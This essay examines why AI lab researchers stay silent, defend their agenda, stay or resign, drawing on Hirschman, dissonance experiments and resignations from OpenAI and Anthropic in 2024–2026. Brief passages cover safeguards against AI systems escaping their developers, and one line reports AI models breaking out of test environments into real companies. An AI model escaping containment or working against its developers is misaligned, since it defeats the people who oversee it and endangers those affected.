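Very high pay can silence people who could easily find other work. An interviewee in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) said that developers now worry more about whether they could get another job, but thought most of those who kept quiet did so because their present job was secure and well paid. At a frontier lab, a rival's offer would reassure an engineer who fears unemployment, but would do much less for one who is waiting for shares to vest, unless the rival made up the loss.

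The H-1B visa lets a foreign professional live in the United States while working for a sponsoring employer. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees said that Indian engineers on this visa often have to find new work quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. He would not leave a job without another arranged. Two researchers with the same skills and doubts could therefore behave differently because only one is a citizen.

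Rank helped in a few cases. One respondent moved to another project fairly easily because he was senior and there were plenty of other projects. Someone junior in a group with a single agenda has neither advantage. Another interviewee suggested rising into management first and changing things from there, but admitted that getting promoted would mean compromising the ideals that motivated the plan.

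A secure contract did not always protect a person's career. A director told one interviewee, an international aid worker, that he couldn't fire them but that their career was as good as over because the sector was small. AI safety is also a small field, so a researcher with strong legal protection may still keep quiet if the director's friends run the few other places that might hire them.

Pleasant managers could also make it harder to speak up. Several people found it difficult to object because the boss was friendly or the owner had tried to bond with them. One found it easier to object when working remotely, because he cared less what his manager thought. This kind of silence has little to do with fear, and a director proud of a warm, informal group could easily miss it.

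These engineers were a different group from the AI researchers whose bargaining power impressed Belfield. Most of them worked as contractors, sold to other businesses, or wrote software for companies outside the technology industry, and only one worked for a very large technology firm at the time. Widder and colleagues criticize Belfield for describing the AI community as organized, a description they think fits only its most privileged members. Most of their interviewees were building some kind of "smart" machine, but none of those working on AI described themselves as part of an organized community, and one had tried to start a union alone.

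## Staff who come to defend the agenda

One researcher may keep quiet about disagreeing with the agenda, while another in the same job, with equally poor prospects elsewhere, may come to think it is sound and sincerely defend it to new colleagues and funders. Hirschman attributed this change to what a member had given up to join. Some psychologists have since reported that people also think better of a system once they believe they can't leave it.

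Suppose a mathematician turns down a job in finance and spends four years learning techniques that only one research group uses. In the fifth year, a colleague shows that the techniques fail on a very simple neural network. If the failure is serious, the mathematician may have given up four years and a finance salary for very little. It is more comfortable to decide that the network was an odd case, and the mathematician may do so while sincerely believing that they judged the result on its merits.

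### Staying without noticing the decline

In chapter 7 of his book, Hirschman argued that members who gave up a lot to join have a reason to deceive themselves, because admitting that the organization has gone wrong means admitting that they gave up too much. He called the result *unconscious loyalist behavior*. Members stay without noticing a decline that an outside observer would see, and they don't complain because they aren't discontented.

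The definition depends on the outside observer being right, and a critic who can't persuade a group's staff will be tempted to conclude that the staff are deceiving themselves.

Hirschman did not expect the self-deception to last. Suppose the gap between what a group does and what the evidence supports widens by one point a year. A researcher who gave up little to join starts objecting when the gap reaches 2 points, while one who gave up a great deal may notice nothing until it reaches 5. By then there is more to object to, and Hirschman expected the second researcher to fight harder than the first, because getting the organization back on course would show that joining had been worthwhile. His diagram of voice against disagreement shows the line for such members starting later and then rising higher.

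If he was right, a director with very dedicated recruits will hear about problems late, and from people who are suddenly very angry.

These researchers sincerely believe in the agenda. They would defend it to a friend just as they do to the director, and they would bet on it. Specialists who resist a new agenda because it would make their skills useless may instead admit to a friend that the old one is weak.

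### Two initiation experiments

Hirschman was relying on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to Festinger, people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict, and they relieve it by changing one of them. For example, the belief "I went through something awful to join this group" conflicts with "this group is boring." A member could decide that joining wasn't so awful, but the worse it was, the harder that is to believe, so it is easier to decide that the group is interesting.

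Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested this in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959). They recruited 63 college women for discussions about the psychology of sex and randomly assigned them to three conditions. To prove they could discuss the subject without embarrassment, women in the severe condition had to read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels aloud to a male experimenter. Those in the mild condition read five tamer words, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then listened through headphones to what they thought was the group's current meeting. They actually heard a recording about sexual behavior in animals that Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could.

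Women who had been through the severe initiation gave the discussion an average total rating of 97.6, compared with 81.8 after the mild initiation and 80.2 after none. The researchers assigned the women to the conditions at random, so we can't explain the difference by saying that keener women had put up with more.

But there were other possible explanations. Relief after an embarrassing experience might make anything that follows seem pleasant, and the explicit passages might have made the women more curious about later meetings. Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, tried to rule these out by using electric shocks instead. Some women received the shocks as a screening test for a discussion group. Others received them in what seemed to be an unrelated experiment, then heard the same discussion. If relief were the cause, stronger shocks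 should have raised the ratings in both groups, but they did so only among women who took the shocks to join. To check whether pride was responsible, the researchers also told only some of the women that they had passed. They concluded that suffering for the sake of joining was the best explanation.

Both experiments measured opinions soon after the initiation. The group never got worse, and nobody had a chance to try to improve it. The experiments therefore support the first part of Hirschman's argument, that a difficult initiation makes people think well of a group, but they don't show whether the same people later become its fiercest critics.

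Finishing a doctorate takes years of training, far more effort than reading obscene words aloud, which should strengthen the effect. But doctoral students also gain knowledge, so a mathematician who admires a research program after four years of study may have learned why it is good.

### The experiment in Appendix E

In Appendix E of the book, Hirschman and the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Mark Snyder proposed a separate experiment to test the later part of his prediction. Participants would join a group that became steadily more disappointing, with three levels of initiation and two levels of difficulty in leaving. The researchers expected people who had been through the most severe initiation to defend the group at first and then criticize it more sharply than anyone else.

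In real jobs, a harder initiation usually goes with a greater loss on leaving, so it is useful to vary the two separately. The table describes an invented researcher for each combination, leaving out the middle level of initiation.

| | Cheap to leave | Costly to leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to join** | A programmer who joined last year and gets regular offers | An engineer on a work visa who took the first job available |
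| **Costly to join** | A mathematician who gave up a career in finance, and whom several universities would hire | A theorist who spent six years on techniques that only this group uses |

If people defend an agenda to justify what they gave up for it, the mathematician and the theorist should both defend it. If they defend it because they feel trapped, the engineer and the theorist should. A single-agenda organization is likely to employ many people like the theorist, and because both explanations predict that they will defend the agenda, watching them would not tell us which is correct.

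No results from the experiment seem to have been published, and it is unclear whether anyone ran it. As a result, Hirschman's most distinctive prediction about difficult entry, that members first defend the organization and later use voice unusually strongly, has been tested much less than the idea that people come to like what they suffered for.

### What people think of a place they can't leave

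The engineer in the table gave up almost nothing to join, so Hirschman's argument provides no motive for self-deception. Kristin Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay suggested one in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (2010). People find it unpleasant to live under a system they consider unfair, and more so when they can't leave. Those who can't leave therefore have a motive to see the system as fair.

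In one of their experiments, Canadians read that moving abroad would become either harder or easier. They then read about inequality between men and women in Canada, and judged how much of it came from an unfair system and how much from real differences between the sexes. Those who read that leaving would become harder blamed the system less. Emigration rules have no bearing on whether women are treated fairly, so what the participants read about moving should not have changed their answer. The article's further experiments supported the view that people were motivated to see the system as less to blame.

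This implies that a theorist may start to think better of their group's proofs after hearing that the only comparable group has stopped hiring, even though the proofs haven't changed.

People also often react to a restriction by resenting it, which psychologists call reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons tried to explain when each reaction occurs. Their participants read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely take effect. Others read that the lower limits would probably take effect, but that officials could still vote them down. A comparison group read nothing about a new law.

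People who thought the law was certain supported lower limits more than the comparison group did, while those who thought it might still fail supported them less. The restriction was the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether people thought resisting could still stop the law.

This may help reconcile two of Hirschman's ideas, that people with nowhere else to go will argue hardest and that some members stop noticing anything to argue about. A theorist who can't leave but knows the director will review the agenda in June still has something to gain by resisting. If a five-year grant has already fixed the agenda, the same theorist may come to accept it. On this reading, a group could turn doubters into defenders just by announcing that a decision is final. This extrapolates a long way from speed limits, and a professional researcher has more reason than a driver to keep checking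 whether the decision was right.

Matolcsi's case fits the emigration result poorly, since he felt trapped at ARC but never came to believe in its program. The 2012 result may explain why, because he had never regarded the question as closed. One person can't refute an effect that appears only as an average difference between groups, but his case shows that feeling trapped isn't enough to make someone believe in a program.

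### Is the price of entry really what matters?

Mark Van Vugt and Claire Hart compared explanations of loyalty in *Social Identity as Social Glue* (2004). In their experiments, people worked in small groups on tasks where members could contribute to a shared good, and then had the chance to leave for something more attractive. Those who identified strongly with their group were more likely to want to stay. Their very favorable view of the group explained this better than a wish to justify what they had already put in or a belief that abandoning a group is wrong.

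The groups were temporary and nobody had spent years in them, so the result may understate how much sunk costs matter in a career. It does suggest that a researcher can become a devoted defender of the agenda without giving up much. Someone who joined six months ago, likes the people and has started saying "we" may be as hard to persuade as the theorist who gave up a career.

Research on hazing, the humiliating or painful treatment of new members, supports the same conclusion. Cimino and Thomas (2022), in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's months-long induction and found little support for the idea that harsher treatment creates solidarity. Cimino told The Daily Texan, a student newspaper, that severity had slight positive relationships with solidarity, but that how much fun the recruits were having mattered far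 more (*Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities*, 2022).

A fraternity is much more like a demanding research group than an experiment with headphones is. But Cimino and Thomas couldn't assign the hazing at random, and every recruit they followed had chosen to join the same fraternity. Their result suggests that severity probably didn't have a strong effect there, but it doesn't show that severity never matters.

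### The large replication of 2024

Dissonance theory itself has also been challenged. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated one of its standard experiments in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people, more than any earlier dissonance study.

"Induced compliance" means getting people to act against their own opinion. The researchers asked students to write arguments for an unpopular university policy, in most places higher tuition. They reminded some students of their freedom to refuse, told others to write the arguments, and had a third group write about something neutral. According to the theory, students who feel free to refuse can't blame the essay on an order, so they should feel more dissonance and shift their opinion further toward the policy.

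The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Average support for the policy was 2.60 among those reminded that they could refuse and 2.66 among those told to write. The small study on which the replication was modeled, with ten people in each condition, had reported a very large effect.

Arguing for the policy made students more favorable to it. Students who wrote on the neutral topic averaged 2.14, about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. A typical student who had argued for the policy would be more favorable to it than about 60 out of 100 students who had not.

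Research staff often have to make the case for an agenda. A doubtful researcher who drafts a grant application, for example, must collect the best arguments for the program and leave out most of the others. If the result applies to research staff too, the researcher will finish slightly more favorable to the agenda, whether they volunteered or the director insisted. The study measured opinions immediately afterward, so it doesn't show whether the shift lasts or builds up over repeated applications.

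Dissonance may not be the reason for the shift either. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those given the neutral topic. But among the students reminded that they could refuse, those who felt worse were less favorable to the policy afterward. If discomfort had changed their opinions, we might have expected them to be more favorable. Perhaps opinions shifted just because listing arguments for something makes those arguments easier to remember.

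Critics of the replication argued that it had not created a real contrast, because students told to write still rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale and so may have felt dissonance too. Several members of the replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of freedom in the same condition, and that their researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. Other critics reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer had moved further toward it. The team answered that students with strong opinions may both feel less free and change their minds less, which would produce the same pattern.

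Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory. They tested only one procedure, and the initiation experiments use another. Their paper also lists about a hundred earlier induced-compliance studies. None had preregistered its analysis (published a plan before collecting the data) or averaged more than 70 people per condition, and most had far fewer. Aronson and Mills's initiation experiment had 21 per condition, so anyone who doubts the old essay studies because of their size should also be cautious about the initiation result.

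*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, looks for the effect outside the laboratory, in research on military conscription, fraternity hazing and religious movements whose prophecies failed. It argues that people in these settings did not come to justify what they had been through. In their famous book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger and two colleagues reported that a small group started recruiting more eagerly after the flood it expected didn't come. The commentary draws on new archival work on that book and on other movements, and concludes that such groups tend not to survive a failed prophecy. By analogy, a research group whose central conjecture turns out to be false may be more likely to break up than to believe in it more strongly.

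People who chose an agenda may be more prone to self-justification than people who joined later. In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing research and development money between two divisions of a company. When their first choice had done badly, students gave that division about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who took over after someone else's bad choice gave it about $9 million. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings in a preregistered replication. A founding director may therefore have the most to justify in a research group, though outsiders who worry about self-deception tend to ask about the staff.

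The evidence that a difficult entry makes people defend a group is weaker than Hirschman had reason to think in 1970. Liking the group and identifying with it seem to better explain why people stand up for it. The emigration and speed limit experiments remain suggestive, but nobody seems to have repeated them on a scale close to that of the 2024 replication.

### Three ways to become a believer

A researcher with few outside options who defends the agenda at every opportunity may have good evidence for it. The group may have hired them because they already believed in it. Or their belief may be motivated, meaning they would drop it if leaving were easier or if they had sacrificed less to join.

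Selection at hiring can produce unanimous support without anyone deceiving themselves. For example, 200 mathematicians might read about a research program, of whom 180 think it hopeless and the other 20 apply. If the group hires ten of the applicants, a visitor will find ten capable people who all believe in the program. The visitor might easily be impressed, even though 90% of the mathematicians who read about the program thought it hopeless.

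A demanding entry process can strengthen staff's loyalty to the agenda by discouraging less committed people from joining. In a 2024 article, Cimino and two colleagues studied who dropped out of a fraternity, to assess whether demanding inductions select for commitment. Where they do, the people who get through will be committed even if the induction didn't change their opinions.

Selection also makes new recruits too optimistic on average. If the program has a 10% chance of success and the mathematicians' guesses are scattered around that figure, the people who apply will be those who guessed highest, perhaps 30%. As they learn more, honest researchers should move down toward 10%. So if only selection and learning mattered, veterans should be less confident than newcomers. Self-justification would tend to make veterans more confident, since they have invested the most. But comparing the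 two groups on a single day would be misleading, because veterans who lost confidence may have left. A study would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

A good outside offer makes for a better test, because it changes a researcher's motives without changing the mathematics.

| What happens | If evidence explains the belief | If selection explains it | If the belief is motivated |
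|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher is hired | They may start out doubtful | They already believe | They may start out doubtful |
| An important experiment fails | They become less confident | They become less confident, if they are still learning | They explain the failure away while leaving is costly |
| A good outside offer arrives, with no new results | No change | No change | They become less confident soon afterward |

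The last row applies most clearly to people who believe in the agenda because they feel trapped. A job offer doesn't undo the sacrifices someone made to join, so a person who is justifying those sacrifices might keep defending the agenda even with three offers. Checking whether people still defend the agenda after they receive offers could therefore distinguish Hirschman's account from the one based on inescapability.

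A sudden change of view after an offer wouldn't show whether the researcher's earlier defense of the agenda was sincere. The researcher may have had doubts all along and only now feel safe enough to mention them, which would make this a case of silence. Distinguishing the two would require the researcher's private estimates from before the offer, for example from an anonymous quarterly forecast among colleagues. An estimate that was always low would mean the researcher had been hiding a disagreement, while one that started high and then fell would mean the belief itself had changed.

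People also don't receive offers at random. Many start applying because they have begun to doubt the agenda, so the doubt may have caused the offer. Interviews can supply new arguments too, since a rival group will probably ask why the candidate's present program should work. A change in the job market that nobody in the group had sought would be more informative.

For example, suppose a new institute unexpectedly begins hiring theorists but not experimentalists. Before the announcement, a group's theorists privately gave its agenda a 30% chance of success on average, and its experimentalists gave it 22%. Three months later, with no new results, the theorists' average is 20% and the experimentalists' is 21%. Both had read the same papers and heard the same news, so the theorists' extra fall of nine points would be fairly good evidence that their earlier confidence came partly from having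 nowhere else to work, though with only a handful of people in each category, it could also be due to chance.

Researchers who turn down a job offer might become more confident in the agenda, because they have now given up something else for it. Those who accept have a new reason to think the old agenda was bad, since that makes leaving look wise. A former employee's harsh verdict can therefore be motivated by the same wish to justify a choice as a current employee's praise. The best time to ask researchers what they think of the agenda is after they receive an offer and before they decide.

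Directors of AI safety groups often give their own programs low odds of success, as Christiano does for ARC's most ambitious goals. This doesn't rule out self-deception, because a researcher can defend an unlikely program by raising their estimate of how much good success would do, or lowering their estimate of the value of their other options. Those estimates are harder to check than a theorem. A survey limited to the chance of success could miss the motivated part of the belief, and would have missed Matolcsi's motivated reasoning, which was about whether he should stay at ARC.

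## Staying to prevent something worse, or leaving to protest

Some researchers object to what their organization does and have good offers elsewhere, but stay because they think it would do more harm without them. If Matolcsi was right about ARC, some talented people were wasting their time there. By contrast, a safety researcher at a frontier lab may believe that the company is building something that could kill everyone. Resigning would not protect the researcher and might make that outcome more likely.

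In chapter 7 of his book, Hirschman discussed organizations whose output affects people whether or not they belong. He called harmful output of this kind a *public evil*. For example, a parent who moves a child out of a declining public school still lives in a town where most people went to that school, and the school may decline further because the parent has left.

Hirschman set two conditions for preventing something worse to be a reason to stay. The member's departure must make the organization's output worse, and the member must still care about that output after leaving. A good cook who quits a bad restaurant meets only the first condition, because the food will get worse but the cook doesn't have to eat it.

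When both conditions hold, a member can find it harder to leave an organization as it gets worse. Each bad decision makes them more certain that someone has to stay and prevent the worst.

Hirschman was suspicious of the argument for staying to prevent something worse, because he thought people usually used it to excuse opportunism. He reluctantly made an exception for organizations that can do the most extreme harm, such as the governments of the most powerful states. He argued that the more dangerous their policies are, the more we need some sensible officials who are too spineless to resign, because they will still have influence when a crisis comes. Their spinelessness is useful only if they speak up at that moment. He also thought the governments of his day had too many spineless officials.

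### When growing danger is a reason to stay

Suppose a researcher would be better off by 2 in another job, counting pay, stress and everything else except the danger from AI. A catastrophe would cost the researcher 1,000 wherever they worked. If staying lowers the probability of catastrophe by d, the researcher should stay when

1,000 × d > 2,

which means d has to be more than 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point.

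The overall probability of catastrophe doesn't appear in this formula. If that probability rises from 10% to 30% while the researcher's influence stays the same, the reason to stay is no stronger than before. Hirschman's paradox holds only if insiders have more influence as things get worse, perhaps because a careless lab has many easy precautions left to take. If things are getting worse because the leaders have stopped listening, d is falling, and the researcher has less reason to stay even though the danger is greater.

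The formula also shows why people can easily use this argument to excuse themselves. Nobody can observe a change of a fifth of a percentage point in the probability of something that has never happened, so a well-paid researcher who wants to believe they made that much difference will never see evidence against it.

Leaving may also lower the probability of catastrophe, if the researcher then presses the company to change from outside. If a public protest would lower it by v, the researcher should stay only when d exceeds v by more than 0.002. Hirschman raised the same question when he asked at what point a member can fight a mistaken policy more effectively from outside than from inside.

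### The officials who doubted the Vietnam War

In chapter 8 Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. He relied on a 1968 article by James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House. According to Thomson, when Under Secretary of State George Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and occasionally asked him to give his objections. The escalation continued, though Ball could feel he had fought for what was right and his colleagues could feel they had heard the other side. When Bill Moyers, another doubter, arrived at meetings, President Johnson would greet him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

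Hirschman thought the dissenters had made a bad bargain. They could speak freely only as members of the team, which meant giving up the threat to resign in protest, their strongest means of influence. Colleagues who know in advance what someone will say can also discount it. The dissenters may have accepted these terms because even a slight influence over so powerful a government seemed worth having.

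A lab could treat its safety staff in the same way without anyone intending it. Suppose the head of a safety team objects to every new model, and managers set aside ten minutes before each launch to hear the objections. By the fifth launch, everyone knows what the objections will be. If the next model is much more dangerous, the managers will have trouble telling this objection from the earlier ones. A safety lead who had approved three of the launches, and had said what would make them resign, would be harder to ignore.

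### Would the lab be less safe without them?

The most detailed case for staying is *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 piece by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagines a company in a great hurry where only ten employees take seriously the risk of AI systems working against their developers. The ten have so little political capital that they can keep their jobs only if firing them is more trouble than leaving them alone. Their safety measures have to use few resources and can't slow down their colleagues, who would soon undo any that did.

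Within those limits, the ten could collect evidence of danger to show their managers and add safeguards that make it harder for an AI system to escape. They could also try to produce a model that people could reasonably trust with further safety work. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. He thinks they could substantially reduce the risk if they were very thoughtful, particularly if researchers outside the company developed techniques for them to use.

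Several people who replied to Shlegeris thought he was too hopeful. A commenter named Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost anything useful would affect everyone else's work. The exception was checking records of the company's internal AI use after the fact, which would disrupt few people. Rohin also thought 0.3% was a more realistic share of computing power. Ten people out of a thousand might start with 1%, but they would get less because the company would value their research less than other people's. Another commenter pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its own team for controlling superhuman AI, a promise it did not keep.

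These objections make d smaller, but for a lab with almost no safety staff it could still easily exceed a fifth of a percentage point. Its size depends a good deal on how many colleagues work on safety. In a reply that appears to be his, Shlegeris said he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where many people would try to put reasonable safeguards in place, so one more would add much less.

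On this view, people have the most reason to stay at the companies where they are probably least happy. In the same reply, he said that most of the people he had talked to who left a company because it wasn't cautious enough had found working there very unpleasant and had expected to do better research elsewhere.

The argument for staying applies mainly to people whose work makes the lab safer. An engineer who makes models more capable may slow the lab slightly by leaving. To justify staying, that engineer would have to rely on having influence over colleagues or being there to speak up in a crisis.

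### Would someone worse take the job?

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, urged everyone working at a frontier AI company to quit. In 2016 she had favored putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, when the company was small enough for them to shape its culture. She believes they had lost that chance by the time ChatGPT succeeded. She argued that one new employee cannot steer a company of a thousand people with duties to its investors and a race to win, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way."

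A commenter asked what would happen if safety-minded staff left all at once and the labs replaced them with people who cared less. Elmore answered that almost nothing would change, because the labs follow their own agendas whoever holds those jobs. Someone else asked why the companies would pay such high salaries to people who didn't help, and another reader replied that staff can be worth a lot commercially without making a company more careful.

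Whether a replacement would be worse depends on how the lab hires. Suppose one in ten qualified applicants would object to a dangerous release. A lab that hires without regard to applicants' views on this will replace a departing objector with a non-objector nine times out of ten. A lab that seeks out worried people for its safety team will probably find another objector, so leaving does less harm.

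A departure can also affect who gets hired. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay feared that companies would come to see employees who worry about misaligned AI as troublemakers and stop hiring them. An angry public resignation might encourage this, which would harm the people still inside.

If Elmore is right that insiders achieve nothing, they lose nothing by leaving, but that alone doesn't mean they gain anything. She thinks they would, because lab jobs keep people quiet. Some have signed agreements not to speak, others want a lab to hire them later, and others defer to friends who work there. She thinks these people could do far more by warning the public and pressing for regulation.

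One critic replied that a job at a lab can give people more expertise and a better platform. The critic thought a recent safety paper from Google DeepMind would have had much less effect on public discussion if it had come from an unaffiliated group. This didn't persuade Elmore, who wanted to rally the public against training ever larger models and didn't expect safety papers to guide what Google did.

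This dispute rests on a disagreement about what governments can do. Elmore wrote that solving alignment isn't tractable but that international coordination is, and she pointed to nonproliferation treaties. Her critic thought a pause would be harder to agree on than any such treaty, because AI has so much economic as well as military value. Shlegeris was planning for a situation in which a company is already rushing ahead and there is little political will to stop it. If Elmore is right about coordination, a worried researcher who stays quietly at a lab is wasting an opportunity, but if her critic is right, a mass departure would mostly leave the labs with fewer precautions.

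### Would they speak when it mattered?

Hirschman excused officials for staying only if they spoke out at the decisive moment. A researcher can do that only if they know the moment has come. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay warned that a company may keep information from moving between teams, or use AI to run its most important project with a handful of trusted people. Rohin thought staff could be left uninformed even without deliberate secrecy, because information spreads poorly by default in any fast-moving organization with a thousand people or more.

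Suppose there is a 50% chance that, while a researcher is at the lab, a crisis arises that will end in catastrophe unless someone stops it. The researcher has a 40% chance of finding out in time, a 50% chance of speaking up and a 10% chance of changing the decision. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, five times what the earlier example required. But if years of good pay and friendly colleagues have made the researcher only 5% likely to speak up, the result is 0.1%, half of what that example required, and the researcher should have left.

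People are probably bad at estimating this number for themselves. A reader of Elmore's post, who had no opinion on whether everyone should quit, suggested precautions for those who stay. They could live well below a lab salary to avoid depending on it, and keep enough friends outside the company. They could also publicly commit to "yellow lines" at which they would seriously consider leaving and "red lines" at which they would leave.

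A specific red line would also restore the threat of exit that the Vietnam-era officials gave up. A researcher who plans to leave "if the company becomes reckless" can always put it off another month, but "if the company releases a model that failed its own escape test" is harder to reinterpret.

Outsiders often can't tell a sincere insider from an opportunist before a crisis. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked for a large funder of AI safety research, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, even as he wrote that companies like it were building something with a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, Elmore responded with one word, "Sellout". The profile's author had seen anguish in Carlsmith's long explanation and thought he deserved some understanding. Neither Elmore nor the profile's author could know what Carlsmith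 would do if Anthropic made a terrible decision.

### Leaving quietly and leaving in public

Hirschman complained that officials who resigned over a policy often gave private reasons for leaving, such as a better offer or a duty to their families. He thought they were treating a public evil like a product they could stop buying. They would still have to live with the policy after they resigned, so they had good reason to keep fighting it.

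By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left over several months, according to Daniel Kokotajlo in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). When Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

People who follow the field disagree about how many of these departures were protests. Shlegeris replied that most of the people he had talked to had not directly criticized their companies after leaving. Another commenter counted about six who had called out OpenAI's recklessness as they left. A third thought at least two of those six had not given safety policies as a reason.

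One former OpenAI employee in the discussion said that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, and that its safety policies were not. This person explained that someone leaving over the policies would first have checked more carefully what they were and raised specific objections. So people who distrust their leaders may argue less before resigning, since they have little reason to propose improvements to leaders whose promises they don't believe.

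A quiet departure keeps friendships and access, which may help someone who hopes to advise the people still inside, but outsiders learn almost nothing from it. A public departure can also leave them unsure why the person left if the message is vague. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on February 9, 2026 and posted his letter online, warning of danger from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises". NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reported that many readers suspected compromises on safety had prompted his exit. Sharma said he would study poetry. *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns* reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week, also with a public statement.

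The two resignations attracted attention for some days, but that same month Anthropic dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models. Stanciuc (2026) recalled this after the next prominent departure, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced the departure in seven posts on X on Tuesday, September 8, 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dates the posts to Monday, but the first post is dated September 8, and the Associated Press report published by PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), also gives Tuesday.

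Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

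He accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

Anthropic's leaders make Hirschman's argument about public evils, but for a whole company instead of an official. They think that if they left the race, less careful rivals would win it and everyone, including Anthropic's staff, would suffer. Coxon thought this argument had led the company to take part in the gamble it feared. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged other lab researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of keeping their heads down.

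Coxon had little reason to stay. He worked on making models capable, so Anthropic lost no safeguards when he left, and it could presumably find another pretraining researcher. In four months he had had little time to build influence. Protesting from outside could therefore be the better choice even if it achieved little.

Two of the colleagues who responded were in a different position: Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, and Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies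 kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He wrote that researchers could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior."

They agreed with Coxon about the danger, and both stayed. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog. Both men do safety work, so they could argue more plausibly than Coxon that the lab would be less safe without them. But Anthropic has many other safety researchers, which by Shlegeris's reasoning weakens that argument for any one of them.

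Ball had argued inside the government, where his colleagues could listen to him and then carry on as before. Hubinger and Marks published their views where voters, lawmakers and potential investors could read them, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so their dissent is harder to contain. But neither seems to have said what would make him resign, and a company whose alignment lead can openly discuss human extinction may find it easier to hear the next such warning without acting on it.

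### Attention and policy after Coxon's posts

By September 13 Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo, who put Leike's resignation post at 6 million and Sharma's at about 1 million. Paddo attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues confirming what he said, which had not happened with earlier resignations. If so, protest from outside depends partly on people who stay inside. Coxon gave the public a reason to pay attention, and Hubinger and Marks, who stayed, made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled employee of four months. If all three had resigned, nobody of their rank would have been left at Anthropic to contradict a reassuring press statement.

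Other explanations are also plausible. AI models had broken out of test environments and into real companies that summer, and more than 1,300 lab employees had signed the July statement on pacing AI development. Coxon's announcement was also well prepared. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. The blog's author took this as a sign of an arrangement with the press. Such arrangements are normal for someone who wants to be heard.

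Members of Congress reacted quickly to Coxon's resignation. Solender reported on September 11 that dozens, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI, but Sanders had been drafting it before Coxon resigned. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI, an idea Lieu had also been raising in private. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill.

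Congressional leaders did not share the urgency. The House had four working days left before the November election, and its Speaker planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centers. Many Democrats talked about AI as a subject for 2027. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their credibility. This lawmaker still supported a special committee, partly so that their staff wouldn't have to learn about AI.

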